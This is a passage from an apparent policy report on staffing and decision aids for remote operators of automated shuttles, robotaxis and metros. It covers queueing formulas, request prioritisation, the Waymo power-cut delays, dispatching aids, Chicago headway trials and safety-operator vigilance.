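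Call centres deal with this using the Erlang C formula, which estimates how likely a caller is to wait. Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, applies it to remote operators. Let λ be the number of requests per hour and μ the number that one operator can answer per hour. Then A = λ/μ is the average number of operators busy at any moment. The 50 shuttles make 25 requests an hour and an operator can answer 20, so A is 1.25. One operator would fall further and further behind. For a team of N operators, where N is larger than A:

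W = (A^N / N!) × N / (N − A)

probability of waiting = W / (1 + A + A²/2! + … + A^(N−1)/(N−1)! + W)

mean wait = probability of waiting × time per request / (N − A)

With two operators, W is 2.08 and the probability of waiting is 2.08 / (1 + 1.25 + 2.08), or 48%. The mean wait is 0.48 × 180 / 0.75, about 115 seconds.

| | Two operators | Three operators | Four operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that wait | 48% | 16% | 4% |
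| Mean wait, all requests | 115 s | 16 s | 3 s |
| Mean wait, only requests that wait | 240 s | 103 s | 65 s |
| Time each operator is busy | 63% | 42% | 31% |

A third operator cuts the mean wait from almost two minutes to 16 seconds. Each operator is then busy for only 25 minutes an hour, and this free time keeps the waits short. Most shuttles don't wait at all, but about one in six does, for 103 seconds on average. An agency worried about shuttles waiting in live lanes should therefore set a limit on long waits, for example on the share of waits that exceed a minute (9% here), instead of on the mean.

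Watching the same 50 shuttles at five to seven per person would take eight to ten people. Most of the saving from remote operation therefore comes from not watching the shuttles, and it depends on the shuttles detecting their own problems. Combining watching with answering requests loses part of the benefit of each. An operator doing both for five shuttles would spend seven and a half minutes of every hour helping one shuttle while the other four went unwatched.

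### Requests that arrive together

The weakest assumption in Erlang C is that requests arrive independently. This is reasonable for requests caused by parked vans, because a van parked in one street is unrelated to a van parked in another. It fails when the cause is heavy snow, a power cut or a fault in a software update, any of which can stop many vehicles.

If all 50 shuttles need help at once, they create 150 minutes of work, which takes three operators about 50 minutes. The average shuttle waits almost 24 minutes, compared with 16 seconds on an ordinary day. A fourth operator would still leave the team busy for about 38 minutes, even though four operators would seem more than enough from the table alone.

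Goodall makes the same point on a national scale. He cites an earlier estimate that 19,072 remote operators could support all driving in the United States if every vehicle were automated and needed five minutes of help once every 397 hours. About 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston at any moment. If they all needed a remote driver at once, the whole country would have too few operators to help them, especially since the operators work in shifts and only some would be on duty. Goodall is writing about governments that deliberately halt traffic, for instance by jamming wireless signals, but an accidental failure would have the same effect on the queue of vehicles waiting for help.

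Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2020), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, model requests that arrive in batches instead of one at a time, as they would in a service called look-ahead assistance. A vehicle approaching a confusing stretch of road sends its data to the control centre, where software simulates several ways the scene could develop. A different person gives an instruction for each simulated scene, and the vehicle uses the instruction that fits what it meets. One vehicle therefore creates several tasks at once, and more if two people receive the same task as a check on each other.

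In the model, batch sizes vary at random, and batches can arrive at irregular times that may depend on one another. Daw and colleagues prove that when the batches and the team are both large, the number of unfinished tasks behaves like the water level in a reservoir, jumping when a batch arrives and falling as people work. To choose a team size, an agency decides how often it can accept having more unfinished tasks than the team can handle at once, then finds the smallest team that meets this target.

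The same mathematics applies to a local network fault that stops several shuttles together. Suppose the 25 requests an hour came in five batches of five. The average workload would be the same, but three operators could immediately start on only three requests in each batch, so at least 40% of requests would wait instead of 16%. Starting on all five at once would take five operators, each busy only a quarter of the time.

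Daw and colleagues conclude that remote teams are already much more efficient than a safety driver in every vehicle. That may well be right for look-ahead assistance, where the control centre controls the size of each batch of requests by deciding how many scenes to simulate. But the size of the batches that would trouble a transit agency most depends on the weather and power cuts, and a new service has no records from which to estimate it. The service can at least calculate the worst case from the number of shuttles on the road.

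### Sharing operators and preventing requests

When requests are independent, larger teams are more efficient. Suppose two agencies each have 50 shuttles and three operators. If they combined their teams, the share of requests that wait would fall from 16% to 5%, because a free operator in one control room could answer requests from the other agency's shuttles. Even with a joint team of five, only 13% of requests would wait, slightly fewer than with two separate teams of three.

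Some requests cannot wait at all. Hickert, Li and Wu (2021), in *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic*, study automated cars joining a motorway. A remote supervisor takes control only if the merging car and another vehicle could both reach the merge point within the next few seconds. If no supervisor is free, the car merges without one. For k supervisors, the share of merges that go unsupervised is:

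share unsupervised = (A^k / k!) / (1 + A + A²/2! + … + A^k/k!)

When A is 1.25, as it is for the 50 shuttles, three supervisors would miss about 10% of such requests, and seven would be needed to keep misses below one in 1,000. A vehicle that can stop safely and wait therefore needs far fewer supervisors than one that needs an immediate answer.

Hickert, Yan and Wu (2024), in *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, tested sharing supervisors among vehicles, using reconstructed traffic from an August weekday in 2018 at 1,097 merge points in three neighbouring Californian counties. Every scenario needed over 99% fewer supervisors than placing one in each vehicle, and sharing supervisors across the counties reduced the number further. The researchers chose neighbouring counties partly because driving laws, local habits and network delay would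 be similar. Differences in these also limit how widely a transit agency can share supervisors.

Preventing requests produced the largest improvement. When other automated cars moved aside to make room, the chance of a merge going unsupervised fell by a factor of almost 5,000 on average. Shuttles would benefit too, though less. If the agency with 50 shuttles could halve its requests, for example by having a loading bay moved, two operators would leave 15% of requests waiting, about as few as three operators do now.

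But the formula only counts free supervisors and does not test whether they can do the job. Hickert, Li and Wu allow five to eight seconds for taking control, based on research into how quickly people can do so, but remote viewers in the experiment by Lu and colleagues needed 20 seconds or more to judge relative speeds. If supervisors needed that long, they would have to start watching much earlier, and the agency would need more of them. Sharing supervisors also gives little protection against failures with a common cause. Two control rooms can help each other when a power cut hits one city, but not when a faulty update hits both fleets.

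### Waymo's ratio and the San Francisco power cut

Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, according to the company's *Advice, not control* (2026). That ratio, about 43 vehicles per assistant, does not show how many shuttles one person can watch, because the assistants answer requests and do not continuously monitor any vehicle. It also counts the whole fleet, presumably including cars that are charging or parked. At Tallinn Airport, each shuttle still has its own remote supervisor.

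The workload of Waymo's remote assistants is hard to determine. Waymo was one of seven companies that answered Senator Edward Markey's written questions about remote assistance, and none of them disclosed how often assistants intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Waymo's cars drive about four million miles a week, or 340 miles for each hour that an assistant is on duty. Hickert, Yan and Wu cite a rate of one remote intervention every 2.5 to 5 miles for the robotaxi company Cruise. At that rate, each Waymo assistant would receive a request roughly every 26 to 53 seconds. Waymo's assistants must therefore receive requests much less often than that, or be able to answer them in seconds.

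When many vehicles request help at once, operators may take longer to respond, as happened during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Nearly a third of the city lost power, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), and traffic lights went dark across major routes. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a person that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but Waymo acknowledged that the requests came in a "concentrated spike" that delayed responses and added to the congestion, in a statement quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

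The city's mayor, Daniel Lurie, said he had heard of Waymo cars blocking some emergency vehicles and had asked the company's chief executive to take its cars off the road, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the disruption an "operational management failure".

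Koopman's description fits the queueing theory. Each request was probably quick to answer, and asking for confirmation at an occasional dark signal is sensible, but applying the same rule to a whole district caused trouble. Suppose 50 shuttles each reached a dark junction every four minutes and each confirmation took 30 seconds. The shuttles would make 12.5 requests a minute, while three operators could answer only six. The operators could keep up only if each confirmation took less than half as long.

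More staff would help only if the agency could call them in quickly. The agency could also reduce the number of requests, for instance by holding shuttles at stops before they enter the dark district. Or it could let one decision cover many vehicles, such as an instruction to treat every dark signal on a particular road as a four-way stop. This could clear most of the queue in a minute, but a mistake would affect every shuttle on that road, so operators should first look at several of the junctions.

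### Which request comes first

When requests outnumber operators, a decision aid has to rank them. The remote operation centre that Tener and Lanir describe scores each request by its urgency, vehicle type and other characteristics, then adds it to a queue. The score can be a simple sum, but the choice of characteristics that raise it greatly affects which passengers wait.

Suppose one operator has three requests. The first came from a shuttle whose door won't close, the second from a shuttle behind a van just past a bend, and the third from a shuttle at a harmless puddle. The agency gives each request a harm score for every minute it remains unresolved. In this invented example, the door scores 1 and takes two minutes to resolve, the van scores 6 and takes three minutes, and the puddle scores 2 and takes half a minute.

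| Rule | Order | Total harm score | What the rule neglects |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | Door, van, puddle | 43 | How dangerous each stop is |
| Quickest first | Puddle, door, van | 36.5 | Serious problems that take a long time |
| Most harmful first | Van, puddle, door | 30.5 | Quick jobs held up behind long ones |
| Harm divided by time | Puddle, van, door | 27.5 | Vehicles that block one another |

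Handling requests in order of harm per minute divided by time needed, highest first, is known as Smith's rule, and it always gives the lowest total harm in a problem of this kind. To see why, suppose two neighboring requests in the queue cause harm at rates w₁ and w₂ and take times t₁ and t₂. If they swap places, the second finishes t₁ sooner, which prevents w₂t₁ of harm, and the first finishes t₂ later, which adds w₁t₂. The swap therefore reduces total harm when w₂t₁ > w₁t₂, or equivalently when w₂/t₂ > w₁/t₁. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), a paper about software agents that share one person's attention, points out that when every request takes equally long, the rule puts the most harmful first.

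The rule requires numbers that an aid may not have, such as how long a request will take, which nobody knows until someone has looked at the scene. The harm from waiting may also rise sharply with time, as it does for a passenger who has stopped breathing, whereas the rule treats every minute as equally harmful. In the example, the rule makes the shuttle past the bend wait half a minute while the operator handles a request about a puddle. An agency could reasonably decide that medical emergencies and stops in dangerous places always come first, and use Smith's rule only for the rest.

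Low-scoring requests can wait indefinitely on a busy day because more urgent ones keep arriving. As with alerts, raising a request's score as it waits prevents this. The aid also has to keep checking whether each request still needs an answer, so that the operator doesn't waste time on a problem that has gone away. The software agents in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* can find an answer themselves after asking for it, and a shuttle's problem can similarly disappear when the van blocking it drives off.

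More elaborate rules account for what happens to the vehicles that nobody helps. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* reviews work by Dahiya and colleagues, who model each robot's condition as changing whether or not the operator attends to it. They calculate an index for each robot that represents the value of attending to it now, and the operator helps the robot with the highest index. *FleetAgent* (2026) makes the decision earlier, using short messages from the vehicles to identify which are likely to need attention. This could let an operator start assessing the scene sooner, but with more false alarms.

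A rule that scores vehicles one by one can miss how they affect each other. In San Francisco, some robotaxis were blocking others. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) points out that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult for a system that treats every vehicle as independent. If three shuttles are queuing behind the one at the puddle, helping any of the three first achieves nothing. The aid should combine the four requests into one and show which shuttle has to move first. The researchers in the Scania study similarly argue that an aid should rank alerts by their effect on the whole system as well as by the state of each truck, because one truck stuck at the entrance to a hub can soon delay several others.

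### Choosing an operator and handing over

After ranking the requests, the aid has to assign each one to an operator. The simplest choice is whoever is free, but operators differ. Some may be better qualified to handle automated buses, for example, as Tener and Lanir point out. Another may have helped the same shuttle ten minutes earlier and still remember the street. Waiting 20 seconds for that person could be quicker overall than asking a colleague who knows nothing about the situation. But always choosing the person with the best record gives newcomers no practice and the agency no information about how good they are. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* reviews another study, in which Costen and colleagues designed a bidding system that balances the immediate benefit of help against the value of learning how well an operator performs.

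*Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (Wolf, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between two roles. A fleet manager oversees all the vehicles, puts their requests in order and forwards those that concern driving to a remote operator, who helps one vehicle at a time. The fleet manager also handles most conversations with passengers and calls the emergency services, so the operator can concentrate on the road. Wolf and colleagues allow one person to hold both roles in a small fleet, though they cite an argument that nobody can understand one vehicle's situation in detail while overseeing the others. They based the framework on the literature and discussions among experts, and have not tested whether two roles work better than one.

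Limiting operators to one vehicle at a time may be too cautious for simple requests. In the road works simulation, Colley and colleagues found that participants were more satisfied with two requests at once than with one. They could work on the second request while the first car followed its path. Colley and colleagues suggest that the limit on simultaneous requests depends on how long a vehicle can go without attention and how many missed requests other operators can handle. The simulated cars avoided collisions by themselves, so a participant who looked away took little risk. But an operator who has told a shuttle to ignore a detected object has to watch it until the manoeuvre is over, so the aid should not offer that operator a second request until then.

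If an urgent request arrives while every operator is busy, the aid should interrupt someone whose shuttle is standing at a kerb rather than someone whose shuttle is halfway past a van. If the interrupted job goes to a colleague, the aid should show them why the shuttle stopped and what the first operator has tried, approved and told the passengers. The colleague also needs time to look at the street, so the first operator should remain responsible until the colleague confirms the takeover on screen. Otherwise, each may assume that the other is watching.

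## Recommendations for managing a whole line or network

Most shuttles in a remote operator's queue have separate problems. On a metro line, though, one stopped train soon delays every train behind it, so the controller has to manage the line as a whole.

The spacing between trains changes first. Suppose trains normally run every six minutes and one falls four minutes late. The gap in front of it grows to ten minutes and the gap behind it shrinks to two. The number of trains is the same, but passengers who turn up at random are more likely to arrive during the long gap. It takes up ten of the 12 minutes, and people who arrive in it wait five minutes on average, compared with one minute in the short gap. The average wait therefore rises from 3 minutes to 4.3. For gaps with mean H and standard deviation σ:

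mean wait = H/2 × (1 + (σ/H)²)

Crowding then makes the delay grow. At each station, about five times as many people are waiting for the late train as for the train behind it, so the late train takes longer to load and falls further behind schedule. Buses bunch together for the same reason.

Where a train stops also affects how passengers can get out. A train at a platform can empty through its doors in a minute or two. Passengers on a train in a tunnel may have to walk along the track, and the controller must first stop other trains and switch off any live rail.

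### Three layers of train control

Automated metros divide the work among three layers of software.

| Layer | What it does | What it may do without the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic train protection | Calculates how far and how fast each train may safely go | Brake a train that exceeds its limits |
| Automatic train operation | Drives the train within those limits | Accelerate, slow down and stop at platforms |
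| Automatic train supervision | Manages traffic along the line | Set routes from the timetable and make small changes to waiting times |

On many modern lines, trains report their positions by radio. Trackside computers then calculate how far each train may go, leaving a safety margin behind the train ahead. This protection works whether or not the controller is paying attention.

The agency has the most choice at the supervision layer. It might let the software hold a train at a platform for an extra 20 seconds to even out the gaps between trains, but require a controller to decide whether to cancel a train or turn it back early, because those actions leave passengers stranded. An aid that recommends such actions also works at this layer, and the protection layer beneath it limits the harm from bad advice. If a controller accepts advice to send two trains to one platform, the protection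 layer stops the second train short and passengers lose time.

This defence fails if the protection layer does not detect a train, as happened in Washington in 2009. It also covers only collisions and excessive speed. Three trains can queue in a hot tunnel without breaking any protection rule, so the controller and the decision aid have to prevent that queue.

### From train positions to a recommendation

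DB InfraGO, which manages most of Germany's rail network, is piloting a dispatching aid. *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (Zieger and Richta, 2025) describes it in unusual detail. The aid serves main lines and urban railways with drivers, but a metro aid would need much the same steps.

The aid starts with a snapshot of the trains' positions, the routes already set for them, the closed tracks and the timetable. It doesn't estimate how many people are on each train, but a metro aid should, because holding a full train delays more people than holding an empty one. In *Deploying Robust Decision Support Systems for Transit Headway Control*, Rodriguez, Koutsopoulos and Zhao (2025) tested an aid on Chicago buses in service. It estimates loads from past passenger counts and the time since the previous bus, a method that will give wrong estimates when a football match ends.

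The German aid then predicts conflicts, such as two trains that need the same track. It usually predicts about 20 minutes ahead, because too much can change after that. The best response often depends on when a fault will end, which is harder to predict.

Next, to generate solutions, the aid lists the routes and speeds available to each train. An optimisation program then searches for the combination with the least total delay at passenger stops, weighted to give some trains priority. Simpler methods resolve one pair of trains at a time and can create a new conflict further down the line. The search considers all the trains in the area together, but it must stop after 60 seconds. The aid uses the result only if it is provably within 10% of the best possible. For example, if the program finds a plan with 100 minutes of weighted delay, it must prove that no plan could have less than 90.

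The search has safety rules and other operating limits built in, so every plan it produces should satisfy them. But the snapshot may be about a minute old by the time the plan is ready, so the aid compares the plan with the trains' current positions and adjusts it before recommending anything. On a metro, this check should include limits that the protection layer doesn't enforce, such as the number of trains allowed in a tunnel section with one set of smoke fans.

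The dispatcher, who oversees a long stretch of line, sees a recommendation to change the order of trains or to change a train's track or route. The recommendation includes the trains involved, the location and the time left to act.

This last step currently works badly. The recommendation appears in a separate window, so the dispatcher has to find the trains in the main control system and then telephone the signal setter, who controls the signals in a smaller area. Zieger and Richta acknowledge that staff leave recommendations unused, especially when there are many conflicts and stress is high, which is when the aid should be most useful. In the planned version, the dispatcher clicks on a warning symbol and accepts or rejects the advice, and the signal setter then does the same. They need to talk only if they disagree. Railway Gazette's *DB InfraGO embraces artifical intelligence to support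 train dispatchers* gives 2027 as the target for a fully digital process.

Zieger and Richta, who work for DB InfraGO, report both positive and critical feedback from users, but give no figures for acceptance or delays. Their account shows that a decision aid can produce advice fast enough for a busy railway, but not how much the advice improves service.

### One stopped train and four behind it

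In this invented example, a metro line has stations numbered 1 to 7. Trains run every five minutes, take two minutes between stations and stop at each platform for 30 seconds. At minute 0, train A arrives at station 7, while train B is at station 5, C is at station 3 and D is at station 1. Train E will reach station 1 five minutes later. Train A should leave at 0:30, but its doors won't close.

If the controller does nothing, train B will leave station 6 at 3:00 and stop in the tunnel behind train A. Train C will leave station 6 at 8:00 and stop behind train B. To prevent this, the aid applies the rule that a train may leave a platform only if the next platform is empty and no other train is on its way there.

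| Train | Where to hold it | Latest time to start the hold |
|---|---|---|
| B | Station 6 | 3:00 |
| C | Station 5 | 5:30 |
| D | Station 4 | 8:00 |
| E | Station 3 | 10:30 |

Every train now waits at a platform with its doors open, so passengers can get off. The fault becomes apparent at 0:30, so the controller has two and a half minutes to hold train B. A 60-second calculation would leave the controller 90 seconds.

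The harder decision is what to do if the fault lasts. Suppose trains can turn back at station 3, where train D stands from 5:00 to 5:30. If the controller knows by 5:30 that the repair will take half an hour, D can turn back and keep serving the first three stations. Once it leaves for station 4, it is stuck in the queue. The aid should show 5:30 as the deadline for turning D back, along with how uncertain its estimate of the repair time is.

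If A starts moving at minute 10, the gap in front of it will be about 14 and a half minutes. The aid may therefore recommend holding the trains ahead of A, even though they have no fault, to spread the gap across several trains. Someone watching only A and the queue behind it would easily miss this option.

On a busier line with trains every two and a half minutes, every platform would have a train. Train B would be leaving station 6 just as A failed to leave station 7, too soon for any recommendation. To keep B out of the tunnel, the supervision software would need a standing rule that holds each train until the one ahead has left the next platform. At this frequency, such a rule leaves almost no slack, so small delays would spread quickly. The agency has to decide in advance whether to adopt the rule.

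### Headway advice on two Chicago bus routes

Between 2022 and 2023, Rodriguez and colleagues tried their aid with the Chicago Transit Authority on two busy bus routes with human drivers. The aid recommended when buses should leave a terminal or how long they should wait at a stop, to even out the headways (the gaps between buses).

A simple version of the advice follows this formula:

hold = (gap behind − gap ahead) / 2, or zero if the result is negative

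If the bus ahead is four minutes away and the bus behind is ten, a three-minute hold makes both gaps seven minutes. The aid's main recommendations came from software trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, in a simulation of the route. The simulated drivers sometimes waited only half as long as instructed, so that the software would learn to cope with this. Such a model's reasoning is hard to check, so the researchers limited its holds and showed the simple formula's answer as a fallback. The aid also recommended no hold for a bus that was more than five minutes late.

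The first trial ran on route 81 on five weekdays in October 2022, when the agency was cancelling 15 to 25% of the route's daily trips because of driver absences. During the morning and afternoon peaks, an extra supervisor at the Jefferson Park terminal told drivers when to leave, up to four minutes early or five minutes late, and recorded each instruction in a phone app. The second trial ran on route 66 over two weeks in November 2023, from 2 to 6 p.m. Two supervisors met buses at three stops where passengers change to or from trains, and asked drivers to wait.

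The researchers compared each trial with the two weeks before it.

| | Route 81, morning | Route 81, afternoon | Route 66, afternoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean wait before | 7.25 min | 8.28 min | 5.13 min |
| Mean wait during trial | 6.62 min | 6.63 min | 4.83 min |
| Trips a day before | 20.7 | 20.9 | 43.3 |
| Trips a day during trial | 21.2 | 22.2 | 41.7 |
| Passengers on a crowded bus before | 56 | 65 | 60 |
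| Passengers on a crowded bus during trial | 54 | 55 | 57 |

(A crowded bus here means one at the 90th percentile, fuller than nine out of ten.)

Afternoon waits on route 81 fell by 20%, but 6% more buses ran, which would have cut waits by about 6% without any advice. The trial also added a supervisor who dealt only with this route. Before the trial, the researchers had noticed that the regular afternoon supervisor managed departures less well than the morning one, so some of the benefit may have come from having another person there.

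The evidence from route 66 is better, although the improvement was smaller. Waits fell despite fewer buses. As expected if holding reduced waits, they were the same or worse before the holding stops and shorter for the rest of the route. The longer transfer times between buses also fell after the holding stops. Still, neither trial had a comparison route, so other differences between the weeks could have contributed.

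Many drivers did not do what the supervisors asked. On route 81, supervisors recorded instructions for 80 of 158 trips, and only 28 of the 80 buses (35%) left within 45 seconds of the instructed time. On route 66, 99 of 174 buses (57%) complied. The two rates are not directly comparable because the researchers measured compliance differently on route 66. There, they counted a bus as complying if its stop was unusually long given the number of people getting on and off, and they set the threshold so that one in ten buses without an instruction would also have counted.

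The researchers suggest several reasons for the refusals:

- Drivers were used to keeping to the timetable. The further an instruction was from the scheduled time, the less often they followed it, even though the agency had told them that it was not enforcing punctuality during the trial.
- Some drivers thought that leaving late would shorten their break at the other end.
- Some stops on route 66 were just before traffic lights, so a driver who waited could miss a green light.
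- Drivers who didn't comply had more years of service on average, and may have trusted their own judgement more.

These are inferences from bus movements, staff records and observation. The researchers did not systematically ask drivers why they refused. They also note that junior drivers may have received different instructions, because delays can affect their driving more.

Waits on route 81 fell even though most drivers ignored the exact time. A simulation by Phillips and colleagues, which Rodriguez and colleagues cite, may explain why. When every bus had a 50% chance of complying, the service still gained 88% of the possible benefit. The benefit was substantially lower when it was always the same buses that didn't comply. A few drivers who never comply may therefore do more harm than many who comply only some of the time.

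The trial concerned human-driven buses and regular service, so it is evidence about how staff use advice, but it does not show that advice makes supervising automated vehicles safer. Most of the problem in Chicago would disappear with automated buses, because no driver would refuse a hold to protect a break. Supervisors would still have to decide whether to give an instruction, and the compliance rates do not measure that decision because they cover only instructions that supervisors chose to give.

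Supervisors also used the app when turning eight late buses back before the end of route 66, a use the researchers had not planned in detail. The app made no recommendations for this, so supervisors relied on their own training. Most of the eight buses rejoined the route well spaced between the buses around them. Eight cases are too few to measure a benefit, but they show that better information can help staff even when the app doesn't recommend an action.

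### Awareness, trust and explanations in control rooms

In *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms*, Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta (2025) reviewed research on AI decision support across industries. They found 81 relevant studies, focused on the 43 published since 2015, and analysed 25 of those in depth. Only two of the 25 concerned railways, compared with four each for electric power and nuclear plants.

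Of the 25 studies, 20 addressed situation awareness, 12 addressed trust and seven addressed explanations. Only three addressed all three, and only 11 involved users in evaluating the aid. These counts don't measure whether the aids worked. Mancuso and colleagues found that studies often mention trust but seldom measure it rigorously, and that many treat explanations as an addition to a finished system.

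This gap is serious because the three subjects depend on one another. An explanation may raise a controller's trust without improving their understanding of the line, and the controller would then accept bad advice more readily. A study would have to measure trust and understanding together to detect this.

This review contains little evidence about metro controllers. Its search terms centred on "control room", "decision support system" and "artificial intelligence", so it may have missed railway studies that use words such as "dispatching".

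The choice of method affects how much an aid can explain. DB InfraGO rejected machine learning for the final decision because it must treat competing train companies equally, and it would struggle to show why a learned model had favoured one of them. Its aid uses machine learning only to suggest where the optimisation program should start looking. Leach (2026), in *Optimising human/AI performance by integrating human factors into the design and operation*, adds that adaptive AI is less predictable, so staff find it harder to understand accurately how it behaves. Optimisation programs can also be hard to understand. A program may prove that its plan is within 10% of the best without showing a controller why train D should turn back.

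### Dutch controllers and semi-automatic trains

*ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations that show what can happen in a control room when trains become more automated but the advice does not improve to match. The simulations, held in Utrecht, involved 13 traffic controllers, six network controllers and seven drivers. Traffic controllers set routes and talk to drivers, while network controllers reschedule and cancel trains.

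The teams managed the busy line through Schiphol Airport, first with ordinary trains and then with semi-automatic (GoA2) trains. In one scenario, several trains ran six to ten minutes late. In another, police activity held a train at the airport and a set of points failed elsewhere. The simulated traffic system did not detect conflicts or suggest solutions.

When trains ran late, traffic controllers' average workload rose from 2.8 to 3.6 on a seven-point scale, and network controllers' rose from 2.2 to 3.3. The combined increase was statistically significant. During the disruption, workload was already higher and did not rise significantly. Trust in automation among all participants fell from 3.5 to 3.2 out of 5 over the day.

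The extra work came largely from a mismatch with existing procedures. Dutch traffic controllers usually handle a small delay by changing when the system sets a train's route, without changing the timetable. The semi-automatic trains followed the timetable, so network controllers had to change it. The controllers asked for more decision support and did not consider the system acceptable for service.

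Everyone had already seen both scenarios with ordinary trains, and participants said this made the second round easier. Practice should therefore have lowered the workload, which makes the increase more convincing. But most of the controllers didn't know the area, the software had faults, and the researchers discarded the performance data because of technical problems. The controllers' request for recommendations is a reason to build an aid, but the experiment didn't test whether one would help.

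### Rare disruptions on driverless metros

Driverless metros have run for decades, but little public evidence shows how their control rooms handle rare disruptions. The Taichung collision is one known case, but it happened too suddenly to show how controllers use advice.

Some more general evidence comes from COMET, a group of metros that compare their performance. COMET's *Role of Operation Control Centres (OCCs)* describes a trend towards centralised control rooms, which metros expect to improve coordination. Another COMET study found that human failure caused most collisions and derailments at its member metros, and that miscommunication and multitasking were the two strongest influences. That study was not specific to driverless lines or control rooms. If the same influences apply there, an aid that puts one agreed plan on everyone's screen could reduce miscommunication, but one that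 adds a window to check during an emergency could make multitasking worse.

Research for COMET also found that some metros put attendants on every train even though the line can run without them. An attendant can look at a jammed door or calm passengers while the controller deals with the rest of the line. A good record on such a line is therefore not evidence that a control room can manage alone.

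### Skill and local knowledge

Recommendations are useful mainly because a disruption creates more combinations of holds, turns and cancellations than anyone can compare in a few minutes. They can also make decisions more consistent. Rodriguez and colleagues observe that two supervisors in similar circumstances can produce very different results, depending on their experience and the information they have.

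But controllers learn to manage disruptions by doing it. If they approve the aid's plan for every small delay, they get less practice at making their own, and they may need that skill when a flood closes half the line and the aid has no valid plan. Automation bias adds to the risk, because a controller who is out of practice is less able to recognise a bad plan. The Chicago trials lasted one and two weeks, too short to show whether supervisors lost any skill. An agency could protect controllers' skills by having them regularly run simulated disruptions without the aid, and by letting them enter their own plan and see its predicted effects. Europe's Rail, a research programme, describes "what-if" simulations of this kind, though the benefits it lists are the developers' own claims.

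Schneider (2026) proposes a method that keeps dispatchers more involved by letting them inspect the reasons for each local decision and adjust the priorities within fixed limits. The system records every change. Schneider tested the method in simulation, which can't show whether dispatchers under pressure would read the reasons.

A different problem is that the aid may lack local knowledge that the staff have. The Dutch controllers said, for example, that the timetable sometimes assumes a train can do 100 km/h when its carriages are limited to 80, and that the time a bridge stays open for boats varies. A plan based on the wrong speed could fail at the first junction even if it was calculated to be within 10% of the best.

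Dispatchers can reject the German aid's advice for reasons like these, and they can rate a recommendation with a thumbs up or down. The feedback is anonymous, which may encourage honesty, but developers can't learn about the bridge from a thumbs down. Dispatchers could pick from a short list of reasons, such as "wrong speed" or "track unavailable", in seconds, and engineers could use their answers to correct the data. The agency should review these reasons before it tries to raise the acceptance rate, because some of the rejected advice will have been wrong.

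## Keeping the on-board operator attentive and ready to take over

Unlike a metro controller, the safety operator on an automated bus may watch it drive correctly for weeks and then have only seconds for a takeover (resuming control while the vehicle is in service). Long, uneventful watching prepares the operator poorly for sudden action, even though it looks easier than driving.

### What has to happen in three seconds

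Suppose the shuttle, with an operator on board, is moving at 20 km/h when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van. The operator has to be looking the right way to notice the pedestrian. Unlike a driver, the operator must also judge whether the shuttle has detected the pedestrian and is about to brake. The operator must then decide whether to brake, steer or leave the response to the automation and, to intervene, move a hand or foot to the controls.

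An operator who has seen the shuttle brake for a thousand pedestrians will naturally give it a moment to brake for this one, and that moment comes out of the same few seconds. If the whole response takes t seconds at speed v, and the vehicle then brakes at rate a, it travels

stopping distance = vt + v²/(2a)

The table assumes a three-second response and braking at 3 m/s², which is firm for a bus with standing passengers.

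| | 20 km/h | 40 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Distance during the response | 17 m | 33 m |
| Distance while braking | 5 m | 21 m |
| Total | 22 m | 54 m |

An aid that saved one second would shorten the total by about 6 metres at 20 km/h and 11 metres at 40 km/h.

Three seconds is only an assumption. An operator could be much faster if already watching the pedestrian with a foot over the brake, or much slower if helping a passenger with a ticket. Most takeover experiments have used car drivers, who have no standing passengers or cabin duties. Their response times are a rough guide at best for a bus, so an agency should measure its own operators' response times in its own vehicles.

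### Watching for something that rarely happens

People are bad at vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the official report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, reviews research on "automation complacency", in which people monitor a system too little, typically because it seldom fails. People become more likely to miss a failure as failures become rarer.

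The minibus operator in Turin who took control every two kilometres had little chance to become complacent. If the software needed help only once every 2,000 kilometres, the same operator would probably take longer to notice a problem. Martelaro and colleagues also cite research in which people reacted more slowly the longer they had been away from driving, however mentally engaged they were in the meantime. Quizzes or conversations meant to keep operators awake may therefore not keep them ready to drive.

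In *Exploring the operator experience in automated shuttles*, Ahlström, Weidel and colleagues (2025) studied all eight safety operators at a test site in Linköping, Sweden. The operators were licensed bus drivers, and most had worked on the shuttles for over a year. The shuttles drive a 3.7-kilometre route across a university campus and through a suburb at about 13 km/h. During the first and last hours of one afternoon shift, the operators wore glasses that recorded where they looked. The researchers had already picked six places on the route and decided which directions an operator needed to check at each.

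Operators missed 58% of the checks behind the shuttle that the researchers considered necessary, 38% of those to the right, and 21% of those to the left. They spent 3% of their time looking at a mobile phone, partly for work, though this rose to about 10% at one bus stop.

These misses do not prove that the operators were unaware of the traffic. They may have seen movement at the edge of their vision, which the glasses do not record, but they could also have looked straight at a cyclist without noticing. The study also did not include drivers of ordinary buses, who might skip some of the same checks. Still, Ahlström and colleagues mention rare events outside the recorded hours in which the operator evidently did not step in soon enough, including shuttles running red lights or driving over obstacles.

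### A phone in Tempe

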